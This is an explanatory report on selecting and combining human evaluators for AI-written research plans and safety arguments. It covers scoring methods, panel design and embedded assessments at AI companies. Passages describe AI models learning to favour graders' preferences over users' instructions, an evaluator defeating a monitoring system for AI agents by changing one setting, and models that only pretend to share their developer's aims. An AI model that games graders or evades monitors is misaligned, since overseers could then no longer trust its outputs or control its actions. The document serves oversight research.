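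This is a good reason not to choose candidates by their truth-serum scores or rely on the scores to keep them honest. But metapredictions take little time to collect, and they can help the funder decide which disagreements to investigate. If 30% of candidates call a plan flawed when the group predicted 15%, the funder should read the minority's written reasons and ask a specialist to check them. The specialist's findings are evidence for or against the minority's skill, regardless of whether the theory behind the scores holds or how surprisingly common the objection was.

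The funder can also calculate truth-serum scores on old plans and compare them with the outcomes, but it may have too few plans to get a clear answer. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies in which 30 ideal respondents judged 50 questions. The surprisingly popular rule was better than a majority vote, but its advantage was statistically significant in only about 40% of the studies.

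## Choose evaluators for frontier AI outputs

Most of the evidence so far comes from fields such as geopolitics and medicine, where nobody wrote the cases to please the judges. AI developers, by contrast, often train their models on graders' approval. A funder that hires people to grade AI-written research plans, or a company that hires them to check a safety argument, therefore has to ask whether the methods still work. They depend on four conditions:

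1. The test uses the same skill as the target judgement. Aptitude tests, seed questions and forecasting records all rely on this.
2. Judges make their errors independently. Consensus scores, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum rely on this.
3. The people who see the truth are not too rare. The truth serum can find an informed minority, but not one of any size.
4. Past cases resemble future ones. Any score on old questions relies on this.

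### How training for approval creates shared errors

Suppose a developer has 100 AI-written plans that would all fail. Ninety have an ordinary flaw, which each grader misses 20% of the time. Ten have a persuasive flaw, which each grader misses 90% of the time. The developer shows each plan to three graders and keeps it only if all three approve.

| Flaw | Plans at the start | Chance that all three approve | Plans left |
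|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.7 |
| Persuasive | 10 | 0.9³ = 73% | 7.3 |

The check removes 92 of the 100 bad plans, but 91% of the bad plans that remain have the persuasive flaw. A new grader would miss a plan's flaw 27% of the time among the original 100 and 84% of the time among those that remain. This happens even though the three graders erred independently on each plan.

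Training a model on graders' approval can make this worse than using their approval only to filter out plans, because the model learns to write more plans like the ones they approved. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a plan with a flaw the graders missed earns the same reward as a plan with no flaw.

The evidence that this happens with expert graders is indirect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. As training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. That finding does not show how often they fooled a human specialist. The study of AI-written plans described at the start measured only experts' approval, not whether the plans worked.

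People with a different background may notice flaws that the graders used in training missed. The funder should therefore ask the developer who those graders were and include some overseers with different backgrounds.

### When agreement measures susceptibility

Suppose the funder asks 100 candidates to judge 100 new plans, of which 50 will succeed. Of the 50 that will fail, 30 share one flaw, such as a convincing but invalid statistical argument. Ninety candidates always miss it, and the other ten always catch it. On the other 70 plans, every candidate is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

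| Measure | The 90 who fall for the flaw | The 10 who see it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 56% | 86% |
| Agreement with another candidate | 75% | 50% |
| Peer-prediction score | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Correct verdicts on a test without the flaw | 80% | 80% |

The ten best judges have the worst agreement scores, and the peer-prediction score also ranks them last. The wrong answers tend to resemble one another here, whereas the honest answers did in the earlier experiment with language models.

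If the funder picks its 12 overseers for how often they agree with one another, it will almost certainly get 12 people who fall for the persuasive flaw. Any two of them will agree on 68% of the ordinary plans and on all 30 plans with the flaw, so the panel will look most reliable on the plans it gets wrong.

The Bayesian truth serum also fails to favor the ten who see the flaw. Suppose the other 90 expect 20% of candidates to call such a plan flawed, the usual share for a sound plan, and the ten correctly predict 10%. The average prediction is 19%, but only 10% say "flawed", so the surprisingly popular answer is "sound". With these beliefs, the method picks "flawed" only if more than 20% of candidates see the flaw.

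A test with known answers would find the ten immediately if it included the flaw. If the funder builds the test from older, human-written plans, the flaw may not appear in any of them, and everyone will score about 80%. The funder could plant the flaw only if it already knew about it. Otherwise, it has to carry out some of the new plans and see which ones fail.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

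Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had written 24. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the ideas without knowing where they came from.

Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a random idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the papers and code, again without knowing who had written the ideas. Each project received four or five reviews. The table shows average scores out of 10.

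| Ideas | Overall score before | Overall score after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after | Correlation of overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19) | 4.60 | 3.97 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| AI (24) | 5.38 | 3.41 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −0.09 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, although that difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The clearest result was the larger drop in the AI ideas' overall score, which fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas.

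Agreement among the reviewers can't reveal this error, because as a group they were too generous to the AI ideas. The error also shows why past cases may not resemble future ones. If a funder had measured how much the reviewers overrated human ideas and subtracted that 0.63 points from every score, it would still have overrated the AI ideas by 1.35 points.

Persuasive writing is only one possible explanation for the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores. Many of the first reviewers wrote that their score assumed the method would work, and the AI ideas may have worked less often. Some AI ideas also promised more than a small project could deliver. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's outputs, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI grader instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer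 criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced the human evaluation this way in six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

The correlations in the last column show whether reviewers could tell in advance which ideas would turn out better. Both are close to zero, but they are very imprecise because there were so few ideas. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ones. The study rules out a strong relationship among the AI ideas but not a modest one. The later scores are also reviewers' opinions, although these reviewers could see the results. Different people rated the ideas before and after, so the correlations describe typical reviewers and don't show whether a few individuals foresaw the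 results.

A funder could use the same design to find those individuals, by having every candidate rate the ideas before anyone carries them out. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a $600 bonus for finishing and $50 per review, or about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. At those rates, testing 25 plans from the newest AI model would cost roughly $72,000 and take a few months. The method works only for plans that a researcher can carry out quickly, but its test cases contain the current model's flaws, including ones that nobody knew to plant.

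### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used an outcome that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Their test had 1,585 pairs, all published after their base model's training data ended.

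The paper's system combined a version of GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that looked up related papers. It chose correctly on 64.4% of the pairs about language processing, beating 25 human experts by a large margin. Guessing would score 50%, so the experts can't have done much better than chance. On the full test, the system scored 77%. Standard models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even when they could look up the same papers.

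The comparison between the two kinds of model suggests that practice on thousands of resolved cases was enough in 2025, while general ability alone was not. Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition would predict this, because a researcher sees only a few such contests resolved each year. The result also fits the record of statistical formulas, since benchmark contests have the measurable outcomes and past cases that five-year research programmes lack.

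For the funder, the format may be more useful than the result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds similar pairs automatically from public leaderboards, using the published scores to determine the winner. A funder could give such pairs to its candidates as practice or as a test, choosing recent results so that candidates are less likely to remember the answers. Good performance would show that candidates can predict benchmark scores, but the funder would need a few replications to check whether they can also predict which results another team will reproduce.

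### Papers from 2014 and their citations

The longest delay in this group of studies is about seven years. The organisers of NeurIPS 2014, a leading machine learning conference, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees' quality scores correlated at 0.546 after adjustment for harsh and lenient reviewers.

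Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the conference's programme, later compared the scores with citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found no correlation between quality scores and later impact among accepted papers. They also traced 680 rejected papers to wherever they eventually appeared, and higher scores were associated with more citations in that group.

Disagreement between reviewers can't fully explain the missing correlation. If 0.546 is the reliability of a committee's score, the score could still correlate at up to √0.546 = 0.74 with a later outcome. Restriction of range probably explains part of the missing correlation, since the conference had rejected most low-scoring papers. If scores correlated at 0.3 with citations among all submissions, and accepted papers varied half as much in score, the correlation among accepted papers would be about 0.15,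 which is easy to miss. Reviewers may also be better at recognising weak papers than at telling good ones from excellent ones.

Either explanation matters for AI outputs, because if a model writes only competent, well-presented plans, graders will face something like the accepted papers, where scores were least informative. Citations are an imperfect outcome measure, though, since they measure attention, and a wrong paper can attract a lot of it. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* interprets the same data more favourably, as a sign that peer review does noticeably better than chance but could improve a lot.

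### AI systems as judges of future science

A funder might hope to avoid the problem by giving the job to an AI system. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models had to predict whether and when an advance would happen, choose its mechanism from four options, and propose a method for achieving it. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

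GPT-5.4, the best of the six models at choosing mechanisms, picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and no model exceeded 53%, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, its answers averaged 5.0 out of 10 overall, and only 3.3 for how closely they matched the method that worked. All six models tended to predict advances later than they came, GPT-5.4 by an average of 9.5 months.

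Some of the poor performance comes from how Wu and colleagues wrote the questions. They turned each advance into a detailed claim, and made false claims by altering true ones. One question asked whether a method would show that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly because it judged that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning would be sensible for a claim picked at random, but this one came from a published paper. Judging a research plan is a different task, because someone has already decided to try the experiment.

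The benchmark is still a good warning about proxy questions. A funder that tested GPT-5.4 only on mechanisms would have concluded that it was an excellent judge of future science. Human candidates might also be better at explaining mechanisms than at predicting results, so a funder that wants to know whether a plan will work should ask candidates that, not only how it would work. The six models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026. AI systems have improved quickly at other kinds of forecasting, so the funder should test any newer model itself before relying on it or ruling it out.

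### How companies chose outside evaluators in 2026

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first such assessment took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors would be much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

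Much can therefore depend on one person's skill, but the companies mostly describe the competence of organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and to understand how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also requires them to be independent, which means holding no equity in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

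A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). OpenAI's protocols have six headings, including security, conflicts of interest and publication, but none is about the assessors' skill. In November 2025, OpenAI had credited its outside testing organisations with "deep expertise" in evaluating key risks.

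Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of how individuals are approved. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Competence is not among the screening criteria, presumably because OpenAI leaves Transluce to judge it.

Public criticism has focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz shared the concern about access but called the assessors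 "four good picks", a judgement of their reputation rather than their measured accuracy.

Legal requirements are no more specific about individuals. From 2028, Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The audit clause that Charnock and colleagues quote requires independence but doesn't mention qualifications. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified" outside evaluators, which leaves open how to establish their qualifications.

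*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers, the lowest of which would certify basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. A common minimum would help because auditors lack shared standards and tools, according to surveys cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). But the earlier evidence on credentials suggests that a certificate would reveal little about which of its holders are better auditors. An accreditation exam would be more informative if candidates had to find weaknesses planted in a copy of a real monitoring system.

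An overall judgement of risk is much harder to test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes evidence that had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can't repeat the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions, and may wait years for an event that shows whether those conclusions were right.

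Because the field is small, evaluators' errors are also less likely to be independent. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR's staff share a blind spot, it could affect their assessments of both companies, and agreement between the two reports would then be weak evidence that either is right. Shared tools create a similar risk. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Two teams that use the same model for such work may miss the same things.

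### Domain knowledge or general judgement

Some of these evaluations seem to need specialists, and others people who are good at weighing evidence on any subject. None of the studies above compares the two groups on the same AI outputs, so the funder has to reason from related evidence.

Specialists have the advantage when only someone who knows the subject would notice a mistake. A good forecaster who had never worked with monitoring systems would have struggled to find the flaw in Anthropic's. Specialists can also check a persuasive technical argument, while a generalist may have to rely on how convincing it sounds. Subject experts did better than superforecasters on the 2022 questions about AI progress, although most of the answers depended on one trend.

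The case for choosing evaluators by general judgement is that specialists often predict poorly. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues knew their field but still predicted poorly, and reviewers with long publication records overrated the AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues. Reasoning tests predict forecasting accuracy better than credentials do, and people from outside a field are less likely to share its assumptions. Their judgements may also differ more from those of the specialists whose approval the developer used in training.

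How common persuasive flaws are could settle the matter. Suppose generalists judge ordinary plans correctly 80% of the time but see through only 10% of persuasive flaws. Specialists are a little too hopeful, and so judge ordinary plans correctly 75% of the time, but they see through 50% of persuasive flaws. These figures are invented. If a share s of plans has a persuasive flaw, the two groups are equally accurate when

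0.80(1 − s) + 0.10s = 0.75(1 − s) + 0.50s,

which gives s = 11%. Specialists are the better choice above that share, and generalists below it. The funder can estimate all five numbers by having both groups judge the same set of new plans before a team carries them out.

The best choice of evaluator may also differ between parts of one evaluation. Specialists should judge whether a safety argument contains a technical error, but estimating the probability of a serious incident within a year also requires knowing how often similar systems have failed. Even for that estimate, the funder should first require evaluators to have the minimum knowledge recommended earlier.

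### Which methods suit which evaluations

The table applies the four conditions to each method.

| Method | What carries over | What fails | AI evaluation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | They show a minimum of knowledge | They barely rank people above the minimum | Deciding who may take a technical test |
| Reasoning tests | They identify weak forecasters quickly | They don't test subject knowledge or resistance to persuasive flaws | Screening people who will estimate risks |
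| Repeated grading | It exposes inconsistent judges | A judge can be consistently fooled | Large volumes of routine grading |
| Seed questions from past projects | They measure accuracy directly | Older plans may lack the newest models' flaws | Research ideas that a team can carry out within months |
| Planted errors | They count real errors found and false alarms | They miss flaws that the examiner hasn't thought of | Code, monitoring systems and the technical steps of a safety argument |
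| Forecasting records | They identify people who discriminate well on many topics | Skill at short range may not extend to distant outcomes or research plans | Forecasts of incidents, test results and the spread of AI |
| Consensus scores | They flag careless or eccentric judges the same day | They reward errors that most judges share | Grading against a detailed written standard |
| Peer prediction | It removes the gain from always giving the common answer | It also rewards shared errors | Large batches of similar outputs, with expert checks on a sample |
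| Bayesian truth serum | Metapredictions show which disagreements deserve a closer look | It misses a minority smaller than people expect | Choosing disputed safety claims for a specialist to investigate |

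## Combine the measures, form a panel and revise it as outcomes arrive

The funder now has several ways to measure its 200 applicants and must turn the results into 12 appointments. The earlier estimates of how good a typical appointee would be all rest on one formula:

expected gain in skill = validity × selection intensity.

Selection intensity is how many standard deviations above the mean the chosen people score, on average, on the measure. If scores follow a bell curve, it depends only on the share chosen. Breeders use the same quantity, and Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* lists it as 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%. For 12 people chosen from 200, it is about 1.985.

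Consensus scores correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on other questions over a few weeks, but the funder wants accuracy at five years. In Tetlock's study of experts, calibration on short-term and long-term questions correlated at 0.53. Multiplying the two correlations gives consensus scores a validity of 0.44 × 0.53 = 0.23 for five-year accuracy. Choosing by consensus scores would then gain 0.23 × 1.985 = 0.46 standard deviations, and the typical appointee would be better than 68% of applicants. If the funder wanted accuracy over a few weeks, the gain would be 0.44 × 1.985 = 0.87 standard deviations, and the typical appointee would be better than 81% of applicants.

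Multiplying the correlations is valid only if consensus scores are related to long-range accuracy solely through short-range accuracy, so that among people with equal short-range accuracy, those closer to the consensus are no more or less accurate at five years. If the consensus contains mistakes that take years to come to light, the true validity is below 0.23. Without that assumption, the two correlations are compatible with any validity from −0.53 to 0.99. The 0.23 estimate could also be too low, because luck in the short-range scores lowers both correlations. If those scores have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for luck gives 0.23 / 0.6 = 0.39.

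Advertising more widely helps only modestly. With 1,200 applicants for the same 12 posts, the selection intensity would rise to 2.665, which would help as much as raising the validity from 0.23 to 0.31.

### Four stages for 200 applicants

The funder first checks that every applicant has enough training to understand the plans. It then proceeds as follows.

| Stage | People | Measure | Time per person | Total | Who goes on |
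|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Reasoning test | 17 minutes | 57 hours | Top 100 |
| 2 | 100 | Forecasts for 25 old plans | 8 hours 20 minutes | 833 hours | Top 30 |
| 3 | 30 | Forecasts for 46 more old plans and 25 new AI-written ones | 23 hours 40 minutes | 710 hours | Top 10 get posts |
| 4 | 20 | What each adds to the ten already chosen | None | None | 2 more get posts |

Researchers carry out the 25 new plans after the candidates make their forecasts. This delays the final choice by a few months and costs the $72,000 estimated earlier.

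The software package *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (2026) calls a design like this multiple-hurdle. The alternative is a compensatory design, in which everyone takes every test and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

Screening applicants in stages loses the funder little accuracy here. The first stage keeps half the applicants, an intensity of 0.80. Reasoning tests correlated at 0.28 with short-range accuracy, so by the same multiplication their validity at five years is about 0.15, and this stage gains 0.12 standard deviations. The later stages choose 12 of the remaining 100, an intensity of 1.67. If forecasts for old plans would have a validity of 0.5 without measurement error, forecasts for 96 plans have a validity of about 0.45, for a gain of 0.75. The two gains total 0.87, but 0.8 is more realistic because the tests partly measure the same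 thing and the 25-plan round will eliminate some people who would have done well on all 96. A gain of 0.8 makes the typical appointee better than about 79% of applicants. Giving all 200 people all 96 plans would gain 0.89 but take 6,400 hours instead of 1,600.

### Avoid counting the same information twice

Suppose the examination has a validity of 0.45 and consensus scores have a validity of 0.23. If the two were unrelated, the best combination would have a validity of √(0.45² + 0.23²) = 0.51. But people who forecast well also tend to be close to the consensus. For two standardised measures with validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation c between them, the best weight on the first is

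(r₁ − c × r₂) / (1 − c²).

If c is 0.5, the examination gets a weight of 0.45 and the consensus score gets 0.01, because the consensus score adds almost no information to the examination results. Simply adding the two scores would be worse than using the examination alone, because the sum has a validity of (0.45 + 0.23) / √(2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.39, compared with 0.45 for the examination.

The Good Judgment Project's data show a similar overlap. Atanasov and Himmelstein added accuracy on half of each forecaster's questions to the regression described earlier. Past consensus scores and reasoning tests then had no weight in predicting accuracy on the other half, but consensus scores on that other half had substantial weight. The funder can therefore leave consensus scores out of the selection once it has examination results, and use them later to identify which forecasts on new plans need a second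 look.

With only 100 candidates, the funder can't estimate such weights precisely. It would do better to rank people by the examination and add another measure only if doing so improves predictions for held-back plans.

### One expert, a selected few or a weighted crowd

Averaging several people's grades usually works better than having the funder's top scorer grade everything, because some people guess too high and others too low. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives an example from Jack Soll, who asks students to guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. One student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35 and the average of three by $30. Going from one person to two helps as much as going from ten to 50.

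A few good judges can also be more accurate than a large crowd. Soll, Albert Mannes and Richard Larrick took a survey of professional economists that goes back to 1968 and ranked the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the ten best was more accurate than the whole group's, and adding more economists to the ten made the average less accurate.

Accuracy isn't the only way to choose the few. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score each judge by

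contribution = crowd's Brier score without the judge − crowd's Brier score with the judge,

averaged over the questions the judge answered. A positive contribution means that the judge makes the crowd more accurate. Suppose 11 panel members give a plan an average of 70% and a twelfth gives it 10%, which lowers the average to 65%. If the plan fails, the panel's score improves from 0.49 to 0.42. If it succeeds, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.12. The dissenter therefore helps as long as more than about a third of such plans fail.

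Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 current events. For the weighted methods, they forecast each event using weights set on the other events. The Brier scores below use the 0-to-1 scale.

| Method | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of everyone | 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Plain average of those who answered at least ten questions | 420 | 0.163 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 420 | 0.227 |
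| Weighted by past accuracy, best only | 220 | 0.199 |
| Plain average of positive contributors | 220 | 0.135 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 220 | 0.117 |

Contribution weights also did better than the plain average on 71 of 90 later events. The poor result for past accuracy seems to conflict with the study of economists. One likely reason is that these volunteers chose their own questions, so a good raw score could simply mean they picked easy ones. Contribution compares each person with others on the same question. The funder gives everyone the same plans, so the difference between the two measures should be smaller.

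A second test used 13 years of forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. For inflation, the best panel was the top six contributors, whose average had 11% less error than the average of all forecasters. A plain average beat contribution weights in panels of fewer than 16 people, but both were worse than the average of all forecasters in panels of fewer than three. Contribution didn't carry over well between subjects. Only 59% of forecasters had contributions with the same sign for inflation and economic growth, when chance alone could produce about 50%.

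These results favour equal weights for a panel of 12. Equal weights also vary less from sample to sample than weights fitted by ordinary regression, another reason that Huang, Broomell and Golman cite in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*.

Not every plan needs all 12 people. Suppose each member's forecasts have an error variance of 0.04, meaning they are typically off by 20 percentage points, and half of that variance comes from errors the members share. The average of k members then has an error variance of 0.04 × (0.5 + 0.5/k), which is 0.040 for one person, 0.023 for six and 0.022 for 12. With six members per plan, the funder could get twice as many plans graded for the same money.

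### When a dissenter is worth a lower average score

The earlier formula for averaging a person's forecast with an AI's also works for adding someone to a panel. If 11 people are already on the panel, adding a twelfth improves its Brier score when

candidate's score − panel's score < 11/12 × mean squared difference between their forecasts.

Suppose the 11 have a combined score of 0.170 and three candidates want the last seat.

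| Candidate | Score alone | Mean squared difference from panel | Panel's score with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.169 |
| Samir | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.167 |
| Tess | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.171 |

Samir is less accurate than Paula but makes different mistakes, so he helps the panel more. Tess disagrees with the panel just as much but is wrong too often. The funder would struggle to prove any of this from 71 plans, because luck gives the comparison between Paula and Samir a standard error of about 0.003. So it should also read both candidates' reasons for the plans on which they disagreed with the others. If Samir was right because he noticed real flaws, he deserves the seat. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* reports that, in economic surveys, a sequential search found good small groups more consistently than earlier methods did. But there are over 86 million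 ways to choose 12 people from 30, and some will look excellent by luck, so the funder should test its choice on plans it didn't use to make it.

Averaging also gives a lone dissenter little influence. If 11 members give a plan 80% and a twelfth, who sees a persuasive flaw, gives it 10%, the average is still 74%. To catch such flaws, the funder should send a plan to a specialist whenever any member makes a specific written objection.

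Choosing people from varied backgrounds doesn't guarantee varied errors. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) reports that small crowds beat individuals, but that demographic diversity mattered far less. The funder can measure how much candidates' forecasts differ instead of guessing from their CVs, but seeing the forecasts may tempt it to pick candidates who agree. In research that Soll describes, people who saw only consultants' areas of expertise preferred a varied group, while people who saw only the consultants' predictions had more trust in those who gave similar answers.

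### What to record from the first day

The panel's forecasts are useful as evidence only if nobody can alter them later. For every plan, including those it rejects, the funder should record:

- each member's probability of success at five years, and their prediction of the panel's average
- their reasons, written before they see anyone else's
- two or three events within about 18 months that would count as early evidence, with a probability for each
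- their five-year probability if each event happens and if it doesn't
- any AI tools they used, and which model wrote the plan
- the funding decision, and the chance that the plan had of being funded.

Someone outside the panel should hold the sealed record and the rules for deciding each outcome. Checking the events takes time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that resolving a question by hand with AI help took a median of about 6 to 12 minutes, and up to 55 minutes for complex ones. At ten minutes each, checking three events for each of 100 plans would take 50 hours.

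### Choose early events that would change people's minds

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend early indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another. For a research plan, these might be whether the team recruits enough participants and whether a small pilot in another laboratory finds the predicted effect. To compare possible events, they propose an evidence ratio:

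difference between average forecasts with and without the event / average spread of the forecasts in each case.

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the panel's average five-year forecast would be 70% after a successful pilot and 30% after a failed one, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both cases. The ratio is 40 / 10 = 4. If the average would be 52% with an early conference prize and 48% without one, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the ratio is about 0.3.

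The ratio doesn't account for how likely the event is. If the pilot has an even chance of success, seeing its result reduces the expected uncertainty, p(1 − p), from 0.25 to 0.21, a fall of 16%. An event with a 2% chance might change forecasts even more but would reduce uncertainty by far less on average, because it probably won't happen. The ratio measures only what the panel believes about the link between the event and the outcome, so the funder should check on old plans that successful pilots did precede successful replications.

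Early events can be less informative than hoped. In a 2023 project on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic. A research plan has a nearer deadline, and its early results bear more directly on the outcome, but the funder shouldn't assume that a few of them will settle much.

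Karger and colleagues also suggest "shadowing", in which panel members answer each slow question and also predict another panel's answer. The prediction can be scored within days. They projected, but did not show, that forecasts made this way would lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons than ordinary ones.

### Make factions commit in advance

Early results won't resolve a dispute if each side can explain them away. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose reputational bets, in which both sides state beforehand how likely they think each result is and how far it would change their minds. In their example, people who doubt long-range forecasting give a 10% chance that a study will find a large advantage for experts, and their opponents give a 50% chance. If the study finds that advantage, the odds that the opponents are right should increase fivefold.

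The funder's panel might be divided over plans that use a new AI-designed method. One faction expects 60% of pilots to succeed and the other expects 30%. If six of ten succeed, the evidence favours the first faction by

(0.6 / 0.3)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁴ = 6.8 to 1.

Someone who began with no preference should now give the first faction an 87% chance of being right. The calculation assumes the pilots are independent, so the evidence is weaker if they all used the same equipment or software.

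To discourage people from going back on their bets, Tetlock and colleagues suggest scorecards named after the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Reviewers rate how forcefully each side dismisses unwelcome results and whether it offers new, testable predictions. For example, one side might reasonably say that four pilots failed because the laboratories lacked experience, but it should then predict how experienced laboratories will do.

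### Updating a judge's estimated skill

Suppose that over 96 old plans one appointee, Marta, had an average Brier score 0.06 better than the average candidate's. Some of that was luck. Under the earlier assumptions about test reliability (a variance of 0.03² for skill and 0.02 for luck on one plan), the starting belief that Marta is average counts for as much as 0.02 / 0.03² = 22 plans. Her estimated advantage is therefore

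(96 × 0.06 + 22 × 0) / 118 = 0.049.

Ten early outcomes then arrive, and Marta does badly. Her score is 0.10 worse than the rest of the panel's, which puts her about 0.05 behind an average candidate. The new estimate is

(118 × 0.049 − 10 × 0.05) / 128 = 0.041.

Marta has gone from well ahead to well behind on the new plans, but her estimated advantage falls by only 0.008. If skill at predicting early events correlates at 0.7 with skill at predicting five-year outcomes, the estimate should fall by about half as much, to 0.045. A result this bad isn't unusual, because even if all 12 members were as good as their records suggest, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one of them would do this badly on ten plans.

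If she continued to do as badly over 50 plans, her estimate would fall to 0.019. A reserve candidate with an estimated advantage of 0.03 would then be the better choice. The funder should set such review points in advance so it doesn't dismiss people after a bad month. It should count several surprises in one plan as roughly one outcome. It can also give older plans less weight, because people's skill changes. Even if it halved the weight of Marta's 96 old plans, ten new outcomes would carry only an eighth of the total weight.

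### Warning signs

Small changes in one person's score usually mean little, but some patterns across the panel call for action sooner.

| Warning sign | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but accuracy doesn't | Whether members discuss plans early or use the same AI tool | Seal forecasts before discussion, retest under supervision and bring in a reserve |
| Scores fall on a new type of plan | Whether everyone's scores fell or only some people's | Set new seed questions of that type and add specialists if needed |
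| Outcomes arrive only for approved plans | How many rejected plans have a known outcome | Fund a few rejected plans by lottery |

A panel's average forecast can get worse as its members come to agree, even if no member's own forecasts get worse. The Brier score of the average forecast equals the members' average score minus the average squared distance between their forecasts and that average. Suppose the members' average score stays at 0.19, but the average squared distance falls from 0.03 to 0.01. The panel's score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18, though anyone who looked only at agreement would think the panel had improved.

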